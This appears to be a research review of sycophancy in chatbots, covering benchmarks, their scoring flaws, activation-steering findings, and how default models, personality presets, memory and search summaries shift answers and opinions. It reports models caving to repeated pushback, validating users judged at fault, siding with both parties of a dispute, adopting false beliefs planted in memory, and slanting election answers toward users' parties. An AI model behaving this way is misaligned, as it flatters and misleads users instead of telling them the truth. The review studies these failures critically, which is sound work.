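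As Ye and colleagues point out, it is hard to decide what a rational reasoner would do. The example assumes that the user is right 60% of the time, but if the user were right about 81% of the time, a drop to 35% would be correct. The same problem affects PARROT, because an experienced physician's opinion on a medical question should carry a lot of weight. The model can't check a user's claim to expertise, and nobody has established how far it should trust such claims.

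Repetition is easier to judge. If the user repeats B without giving a new reason, there is no new evidence, and the probability of A should stay at 61%. A model that treated each repetition as if it came from another independent witness would lower that probability to 51% after the second statement and 41% after the third, and would then change its answer.

In part of SYCON Bench (Hong and colleagues, 2025), the user repeats one generic disagreement for five rounds, and any change of side counts against the model. This scoring is justified because repeating a disagreement adds no evidence, but it works badly when the user offers new evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues applied it to 55 conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna in which a simulated user produced valid new evidence partway through. The scoring recorded a change of side in 25 conversations, including 14 in which the model had correctly revised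 its view.

### Comparing advice with people's judgements

Most requests for personal advice, like the hospital worker's question about her job offer, have no agreed correct answer to check a model's reply against. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models' replies with people's. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others.

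GPT-4o labels each reply, whether from a model or a person, on three features. Validation means affirming the user's feelings or perspective. Indirectness means hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance. Framing, in the benchmark's narrower sense of the word, means accepting the user's assumptions without questioning them. The score for each feature is

*S* = share of the model's replies with the feature − share of people's replies with the feature

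A score of zero means the model shows the feature as often as people do. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and September 2025. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The models were indirect in 84% of replies (21% for people) and accepted the user's assumptions in 88% (60% for people).

The gap was similar for posts where affirming the writer was harder to defend. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer of each post to be at fault. On average, the models showed the three features at rates 46 percentage points higher than the top-voted comments did. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, validating the writers about as often as people did and accepting their assumptions 21 percentage points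 less often.

Reddit users are often blunt, so part of the gap may reflect ordinary politeness in the models. The models may also have a different view of what counts as bad behaviour. To rule out this second explanation, Cheng and colleagues collected 1,591 posts in which readers had found the writer blameless. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view, and the models judged both versions. A model with any consistent moral view should side with only one party. On average, the models told both parties that they were in the right in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

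This is the strongest evidence from the benchmark, because it doesn't depend on how warmly Reddit users write. It could still overstate the problem if a rewritten post left out facts that counted against its new narrator, since even a careful reader might then side with both narrators.

Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the ELEPHANT benchmark counts warmth as sycophancy. They had GPT-5.6 Luna write 50 pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair ended with the conclusion the facts supported, and the other sided with the user regardless. ELEPHANT's validation label applied to all of the honest replies and 96% of the flattering ones. Its framing label separated them better, applying to 10% of the honest replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when the researchers varied the style of the replies, the framing label applied to between 70%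 and 96% of the correct ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote 200 deliberately cold replies, of which only 2.5% received the validation label. They describe such replies as close to ideal by ELEPHANT's standards, although their judge rated 56.5% of them as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared. This part of the criticism goes too far, because ELEPHANT's scores subtract the human rate and Cheng and colleagues treat zero as the target. On requests for advice, where people validate 22% of the time, a model that did so 2.5% of the time would score about −0.2, which also misses the target. The rest of the objection holds, because a model can match the human rate overall without being warm when warmth is appropriate.

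### A bet that costs someone else

In all of these tests, the user gains from the model's agreement and nobody visibly loses. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, changed this by describing a bet. The user and a friend disagree about a fact, such as which river is the longest in the world, and the model must say who wins, so if it sides with the user, the friend loses.

The test used 100 questions about common misconceptions. Each appeared in four versions, with the user right in half and speaking last in half. An unbiased model would therefore name the user as the winner 50% of the time, even if it made mistakes, as long as those mistakes favored each side equally. The table shows how often each model named the user, averaged over the two orders of speaking.

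| Model | User is right | User is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased and always correct | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.0% | 18.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.8% | 3.4% | 43.1% |

Gemini 2.5 (the paper names both Pro and Flash) and GPT-4o favoured the user, while Mistral and Claude favoured the friend. Claude rarely sided with a user who was wrong, but in about one in six cases where the user was right, it ruled against them.

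All four models also favoured whichever claim came last. When the user was wrong, Gemini named the user as the winner in 12.5% of cases if the user's claim came first and 23.9% if it came last. Many tests, including PARROT, state the user's view at the end of the prompt, so their scores may partly reflect this effect.

Ben Natan and Tsur then dropped the bet and compared the questions "Am I right?" and "Is my friend right?". All four models now leaned towards the user, though one did so by less than the margin of error. The researchers call the earlier behaviour of Claude and Mistral "moral remorse" and speculate that training for fairness makes these models overcompensate when agreement would hurt someone. However, the new questions also contained one claim instead of two and asked for a yes or no, so removing the harm to the friend wasn't the only change.

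The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of observations suggests. Ben Natan and Tsur sent each prompt 50 times and treated the results as 20,000 separate observations per model. But they had set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the repeats add little evidence beyond the 100 questions.

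### Which kinds of sycophancy researchers study

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours that researchers call sycophantic in two ways. The first separates sycophancy about the user's *position* (their claims and opinions) from sycophancy towards the user as a *person*. The second separates *explicit* forms, such as open agreement or praise, from *implicit* ones that work through omission, selection or tone. The table shows how many papers cover each combination, and one paper can appear in several cells.

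| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Researchers have mostly studied the kinds of sycophancy that are easiest to score. Sixteen papers cover implicit support for a user's opinion. The reply to the hospital worker, which gave her pension only half a sentence, would be an example if the model played the pension down because of the way she was leaning. Only one paper covers implicit sycophancy about a person's abilities, such as when a model lowers its standards for a user's work without saying so.

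Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They attribute this to a difference between the tests, since SycEval measures explicit agreement on checkable claims, while ELEPHANT covers opinions and feelings. A model that resists factual objections may still be sycophantic when giving personal advice, where training may reward agreement.

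The comparison between the two Gemini results is imperfect because SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while ELEPHANT tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. In addition, Gemini ranked first in SycEval because of progressive changes, in which the answer improved.

GPT-5 is a better example because it was tested on both PARROT and ELEPHANT. It gave in to false expert claims 4% of the time, the lowest rate among PARROT's 22 models. On ELEPHANT, however, Cheng and colleagues found that it was the most likely of 11 models to accept unsupported assumptions in short posts, such as a user's belief that a partner doesn't care about them. It accepted such assumptions about 95% of the time. A developer could truthfully report that GPT-5 rarely gives in to false expert claims, but a user asking it about a troubled relationship would learn little from that.

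### Whether people see it as sycophancy

Most experts agree that sycophancy is a problem, but they differ on which behaviours count as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, 94.3% of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem in current AI systems. When the same researchers rated 24 behaviours, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average over all 106 had a reliability of 0.96, so the group's ranking is stable even though individual experts disagree.

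Much of the disagreement concerned behaviour towards the user as a person. On a scale from −3 to +3, explicit forms averaged 1.15, and unwarranted praise reached 1.74. Implicit forms averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The lack of studies on implicit forms may partly reflect this disagreement.

Batzner and colleagues complain that researchers rarely test how people perceive the answers. Most of the tests above are scored with an answer key or by another language model. Benchmark developers do check the model judges against human labels, but those labels come from a few annotators who follow written instructions, and even they often disagree. The three annotators for FIGS rated conversations from 1 to 4 and gave exactly the same score only a little more than half of the time, although they were rarely more than one point apart.

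Ye and colleagues report that Rehani and colleagues (2026) found three components in what users see as sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Users dislike these to different degrees, so a benchmark that adds the three together could give the same score to a model that annoys people and to one that they enjoy.

But users' perceptions can't replace the other tests. Cheng and colleagues point out that a user can hardly tell from one reply whether a model affirms people too much. To judge that, the hospital worker would also need to see what the chatbot tells someone who is leaning towards staying.

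### Agreement and praise inside the model

Researchers can also look inside the model to find out whether sycophancy is one thing or several. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the network to the next. Researchers can average the activations over examples that show a behaviour, then subtract the average over examples that don't. Adding the difference, called a direction, to the activations while the model is writing should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken it.

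In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer and colleagues used this method to separate sycophantic agreement from praise. They also found an independent direction in the model's activations for genuine agreement, meaning agreement with a user who is right. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation between activations and behaviour because they changed the activations and observed the result.

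A simple count of how often a model agrees with its users combines agreement with users who are right and agreement with users who are mistaken. A developer who reduced that count might end up with a model that contradicts users who are right. If the two kinds of agreement are independent inside the model, it should be possible to reduce agreement with mistakes and keep the other kind. Agreement is also separate from praise, so a model that has stopped telling users how brilliant they are may still accept their mistakes as often as before.

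Sycophantic agreement may itself have subtypes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) sets out to distinguish them, and notes that nobody had tried this before. Its review of earlier work also includes a case in which researchers found a direction in a model's activations but steering the model with it had little effect, which shows that a direction that identifies a behaviour does not always control it.

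### Scores for models from the second half of 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, most of them from July to September 2026, in longer conversations. Another language model played a user who sent five messages and reacted to the chatbot's replies. In one of their examples, a team lead whose colleague has missed a deadline wants a complaint saying the delay was deliberate, but has no evidence. The chatbot fails if it first says that intent is unproven and then gives in because the user asks it to take sides.

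A judge scores each conversation for sycophancy and support. A sycophancy failure means that the chatbot went further in the user's favour than the evidence allowed. A support failure means that it ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices. The test has 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for support. The researchers ran all of them with an ordinary system prompt and again with one with instructions to put accuracy first.

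| Model | Sycophancy failures, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy failures, accuracy prompt | Support failures, ordinary prompt | Support failures, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
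| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 22.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same rate of sycophancy under the ordinary prompt, but Grok was far more likely to be cold. A test that measured only sycophancy would have rated them as equals. It would also have made the accuracy prompt look like a pure improvement by missing the rise in support failures.

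The most common sycophancy failure was giving in to pressure without new evidence, which happened in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the chatbot's first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed nearly all of them. Sycophancy was also more common under pressure in real use. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of the others, according to figures from Anthropic that Ye and colleagues quote.

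The researchers built the scenarios to be difficult, so the percentages in the table do not measure how often these models are sycophantic in everyday use. They wrote two candidates for each slot and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the one it failed. This probably makes DeepSeek look worse relative to the other models than it should. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the highest sycophancy rate, also wrote the first drafts of the scenarios, and it is unclear whether this affected its score. Repeating the test moved sycophancy rates by 3 to 5 points, so the order of Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra is not meaningful, but the gap of more than 35 points between them and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

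## Which model, personality and memory users get unless they change them

The accuracy prompt in the FIGS test reduced sycophancy in all eight models without retraining. A chatbot has many such settings, each with a default value for new users. The most basic setting determines which model answers.

### The model that loads first

Before August 2025, ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default. Anyone who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, had to pick one from a menu. On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, software that switches to deeper reasoning when a question needs it (Fortune, 2025). Three days later, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan, and from 7% to 24% on Plus, the $20-a-month plan.

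Plus subscribers could already choose a reasoning model, but on a typical day only about one in 14 did. Once the software could switch models for them, more than three times as many used one. Their questions are unlikely to have become that much harder within a few days, so the figures suggest that many people had stayed with the model that loaded first.

Altman's figures don't prove that the router caused the rise in reasoning-model use, because OpenAI did not randomly give the router to some users and withhold it from others. The launch was heavily publicised, and curious subscribers may have selected the reasoning mode themselves. The figures don't separate them from people whose questions the router redirected. Usage limits were also changing, and VentureBeat reported a new cap of 3,000 reasoning messages a week for subscribers, which Altman said could change again. A cap mainly restricts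 heavy users, while the figures count anyone who used a reasoning model that day, so the limits probably explain only part of the rise. VentureBeat also reported that the router sent some prompts to the wrong model in its first week.

After complaints about the launch, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Altman predicted that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. But on 11 December 2025 the company removed automatic switching for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say these users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu, and give the reason as "to maximize choice".

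The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, adds that Instant was the fastest and cheapest model in its series and that the change affected hundreds of millions of people. They could still choose reasoning, but when free users last had to select it themselves, fewer than one in a hundred did so on a given day. A return to that level would be better evidence of a default effect than the original rise, but the release notes don't include a usage figure.

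Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive Pro plan could still choose automatic model switching until OpenAI began retiring it on 14 September 2026. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. Since October, the default model has been GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol on most paid plans. MacRumors (2026) reported on 23 November that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol had come to ChatGPT's Chat tab. When an earlier Luna became the free default in August, The Decoder pointed out that smaller models generally make more errors.

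A setting can also change while its name stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the "Standard" and "Light" thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened "Extended" by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February, so people who had chosen that setting for more reasoning got less than before for over three weeks.

### What a line in the system prompt does

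A model bases its reply on its whole input, including the system prompt, and post-training teaches it to follow the instructions there. Adding a line to the system prompt can therefore change the content of a reply as well as its tone, even when the user's message is the same.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes much of the prompt behind "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. The prompt described the model as "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and instructed it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It also required enthusiasm for truth and critical thinking, so it covered the model's values as well as its tone.

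One result was a habit that nobody had asked for. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of the word "goblin". Per response, that makes goblins about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt was only partly responsible. OpenAI had also trained its models to perform the Nerdy personality, and the reward signal for it favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined. During training, mentions of these creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, so a preset that few people used also changed the answers given to people who had not chosen it.

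OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (reproduced in Nerdbot, 2026). It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. OpenAI had tried the same kind of remedy on GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. Such an edit takes effect quickly, but the underlying tendency stays in the model and can reappear if someone deletes the instruction.

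Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to notice. An operator could just as easily add an instruction about how to describe a political dispute, and a user who saw only the answer would have no odd word to alert them to it.

### Personality presets

Besides Nerdy, ChatGPT has offered styles such as friendly, candid, professional, efficient and quirky. In December 2025 OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. The 2.5% figure for Nerdy is the best available guide to how many people use these presets, although it is a share of responses rather than people and covers only one style. If six other styles had each been as popular, the default would still have produced more than four-fifths of responses.

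OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company had brought the model back for subscribers who preferred its warmth. The figure understates subscribers' interest, because free users could not choose GPT-4o but still seem to count towards the total. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people.

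Users who keep the default personality still see it change often. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI edited the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. Less than three weeks later, it updated the model to be "more measured and grounded in tone". In May it replaced the default model again, promising fewer gratuitous emojis and, for some subscribers, more personalised answers. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that even subtle changes to tone or memory can trigger a backlash. Users can also lose a personality they chose, as happened when OpenAI retired Nerdy and moved the people who had selected it to the default.

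A friendly preset might also make a model somewhat more agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompts asking for warmth had this effect, but they did not test ChatGPT's own presets.

### How memory enters the model's input

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as four steps. The software extracts facts and preferences from past conversations, stores them outside the model, retrieves those that seem related to a new message, and inserts them into the model's input. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many current assistants skip the retrieval step and add the stored notes to the system prompt at the start of every conversation, whatever the user is about to ask.

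Suppose the software stored the hospital worker's complaint about her manager as "User is unhappy at the hospital and wants to leave". If she later asks what to consider about a job offer without saying whether she wants to take it, the note still gives the model a cue about what she might like to hear.

The software typically resends the earlier messages in a conversation with each new one. Even without stored notes, an opinion in the user's first message can therefore affect the fortieth reply, unless the conversation has grown too long for the model to process at once.

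In June 2026 OpenAI began updating ChatGPT's memories automatically, with software selecting the details that matter most. For Plus and Pro users, answers can also draw on past chats, files and a connected Gmail account. An icon under each reply lists the sources used to personalise it, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Temporary chats leave memory out by default, so the hospital worker could get a rough idea of memory's influence by asking the same question in one.

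OpenAI sometimes bases a default on what most people have chosen. In September 2026 it began letting ChatGPT use data from new health connections without asking each time, unless users had changed their general settings. Its reason was that more than 70% of the health feature's users already allowed this. New users who would rather be asked now have to find the setting.

### Tests with real users' histories

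For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues recruited 38 American college students to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. On average, each student sent 90 messages, and each conversation came to about 34,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict adapted from Reddit posts. Readers of those posts had judged the writers to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

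Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, and with a short memory profile that software generated from that conversation. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers with no history and the estimated change, in percentage points, with the conversation and with the profile.

| Model | No history | With full conversation | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
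| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three models, a summary of the conversation had a much larger effect than the conversation itself, probably because only the summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. If they are right, an operator could reduce the effect by rewriting one line of instructions, without changing the memories.

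Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers replaced a student's history with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Llama's results are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their views. A model had written some of these explanations with access to the student's history. History alone made no significant difference, but the more accurately a model could guess a student's politics, the more its explanations matched them. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one raised the rating by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The model was asked only for a policy that the government could adopt,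 so it could match a student's views through the policy it chose and the way it explained it, without expressing agreement.

### Profile, topic and length

In a larger experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a history's content from the effect of its length. They tested 14 models on messages from particular invented users, each designed to invite unwarranted agreement. They placed different material before each message and measured how much the rate of inappropriate agreement changed.

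| Material before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation only | −1.45 |

The long conversations each contained 32,000 tokens. The rate of sycophancy fell slightly with the technical conversation, a series of questions about mathematics, science and coding, which suggests that length itself does not cause sycophancy. A profile of the wrong person also made little difference. Conversations with personal content increased agreement even when they came from a different invented user, so the social character of the text seems to matter as well as the facts about the person.

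The profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus at the low end and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini at the high end. The user's current message had a larger effect than the profile did on average. Without any added material, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

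These results conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who found that unrelated text raised sycophancy in three of their models. The two teams used different filler and mostly different models, and one scored advice about personal conflicts while the other scored replies to a wide range of claims. Length may therefore matter for some models and tasks, but neither study supports a general rule that longer conversations make chatbots more sycophantic. Most failures in the FIGS test came after the first reply, but its simulated users also applied pressure, which is absent from a long technical conversation.

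### When a memory is wrong or irrelevant

The largest effects come from memories that point directly to a wrong answer. Xiang and colleagues put a remark before a neutral factual question, such as a user saying their school taught them that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. The share of its answers that matched the false belief was already 24.3% without any memory, and it rose to 52.3% with one.

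*PersistBench* reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on 200 tests of memory-related sycophancy. It built the tests by using a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then keeping the most effective ones. The rate therefore shows that almost every model has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter it.

The benchmark also includes 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using its memories. Scores on these questions were only weakly related to scores on the sycophancy tests. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. A developer may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy without making memory useless.

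Models can also go along with a user who refers to something that isn't in the memory store, and *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether they do. If the hospital worker wrote "as I told you, the start-up guarantees my pension", a sycophantic model might base its advice on a conversation that never took place.

### Comparing the experiments with OpenAI's account

These experiments are consistent with OpenAI's statement that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, without evidence of a broad increase. They measure what happens when a relevant memory is present, but a broad increase also depends on how often that occurs. If a profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points but mattered in one conversation in ten, the average across all conversations would rise by 0.7 points. A company could easily miss a change that small in its overall figures, even if it was important to the people affected.

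The statement is also weak evidence that memory is safe, because OpenAI was not yet testing for sycophancy before release. It describes memory as it was in May 2025, and in June 2026 the company doubled the memory capacity for Plus and Pro users, which gives ChatGPT more notes that could be relevant to a question.

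## How the framing and placement of ordinary answers shift opinions

A chatbot's memory of a user can tilt its answers without making it recommend anything. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. According to preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. Tone and sources hardly differed, so the slant seems to have come from which facts the answers emphasised.

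Switching memory off removes this personal tilt, but not the default tilt every user gets (*b* in the earlier formula). The default tilt can appear even in the answer to a neutral question, such as one about a strike or a food additive.

### What a search summary puts first

Google places AI Overviews, its short generated summaries, above the ordinary search results. Users who don't want one must add "-AI" to the query or open the "Web" tab. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected Google's responses to 11,500 queries in December 2025. An overview appeared for 51.5% of the queries that best represented real use, and for 93.8% of a separate set of questions about American politicians.

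The queries included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. On these questions, 33.4% of the overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model similar to the one behind the overviews. The gap suggests that a company can decide how readily its product takes a side, even when the underlying models are similar. Some overviews may have presented the other side further down, but a reader who stops after the first line won't see it.

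Searching the web also changes how confident an answer sounds. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) put 11,000 real search queries to GPT-4o mini, with and without web search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer in the answers that used search. They were 60% rarer in Google's overviews than in GPT-4o mini's answers without search, although the overviews also use a different model. Words expressing certainty declined less, so the answers became more assertive overall. Answers based on retrieved pages may need fewer hedges, so they weren't necessarily overconfident.

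Huang and colleagues also compared the summaries with the pages they cited. Material from Wikipedia and from longer pages took up more than its share of the text, while social media posts and negatively worded pages took up less. Few readers would notice, because people rarely open the sources. The paper quotes Pew Research Center figures showing that users clicked on a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits.

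### Accurate history with a slant

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in emphasis affect readers, using a sample of 1,912 people that resembled the US population. Each person read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

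The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions. The first came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three, which were all factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the two slanted versions, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data and had it write from that perspective.

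After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over both events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
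| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant. The effect was still small. A tenth of a point is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale and the other nine not moving. Both averages are close to the midpoint between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal", so Shu and colleagues make the change sound larger than it was when they describe it as a shift from the first towards the second.

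The result also becomes less certain when readers are divided by ideology, because the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. A real effect can fail to reach significance in smaller groups, where estimates are less precise. However, a further analysis found moderate support for no effect within each group, which is hard to reconcile with a real average shift. The evidence that default framing moved opinion is therefore suggestive at best.

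The evidence that deliberate slant shifts opinions is firmer. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries moved conservatives by 0.17 points and had no significant effect on the other two groups. Shu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the conservative instructions conflicted with the model's own leaning, which could have made those summaries less effective.

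The experiment covered only two events, both protests for causes that liberals tend to support, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. In supplementary tests, GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even when it was not told to act as a historian. Those tests extend the finding about the model's writing to more events, but not the finding about readers. Because the experiment used Wikipedia as its baseline, it can show that the two accounts differ, but not which is fairer.

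### A summary's presence and its position

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of adding a summary to a search page from the effect of its position. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

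A control group saw only these results. The other participants also saw a 100-word summary, written by GPT-4o, of either the benefits or the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. The summaries used only information from the 12 results, so they added no new facts.

The participants then rated, on six-point scales, their attitude to the food or practice, how likely they were to consume it, and their support for restricting it. In the table, positive numbers are shifts in favour of the food or practice, negative numbers are shifts against it, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

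| Outcome | Benefit summary, compared with none | Harm summary, compared with none | Benefit summary at top, compared with middle | Harm summary at top, compared with middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38* | −0.40* | +0.15 | −0.26* |
| Intention | +0.15 | −0.35* | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Policy | +0.06 | −0.34* | −0.03 | −0.10 |

When the researchers tested both kinds of summary together, the presence of a summary changed all three outcomes. The benefit summaries alone changed only attitudes. The difference between the two kinds was not significant for any outcome, so the results do not show that warnings persuade people more than reassurance does.

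The summary's position mattered less. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than those in the middle, mainly because of the harm summaries, but position made no significant difference to intentions or policy views. A company that moved its summaries further down the page would therefore remove only part of their influence.

Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic and people who trusted AI in general. But the researchers measured familiarity after people had seen the page, so the summary may have changed how familiar they felt. Reading times did not differ significantly between the groups, so longer reading is unlikely to explain the summaries' effect.

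The experiment didn't include a balanced summary or one that people believed a human had written, so we can't tell from it whether AI has more influence than any other prominent paragraph that repeats one side. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided, and participants could not click on the results, whose web addresses were fictitious. Another experiment, which removed AI summaries from people's live searches, comes closer to ordinary use.

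### Narrow questions and broad answers

Xu and colleagues decided what their participants would read, but in ordinary use the wording of the question also affects the answer. Leung and Urminsky (2025) found this in 21 studies with 9,906 people, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. In one study, participants stated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, which tended to match the person's beliefs.

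The match was weak, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24, but it was stronger (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they wrote the search term to confirm what they already believed, so most of the narrow questions seem to have been honest attempts to find something out.

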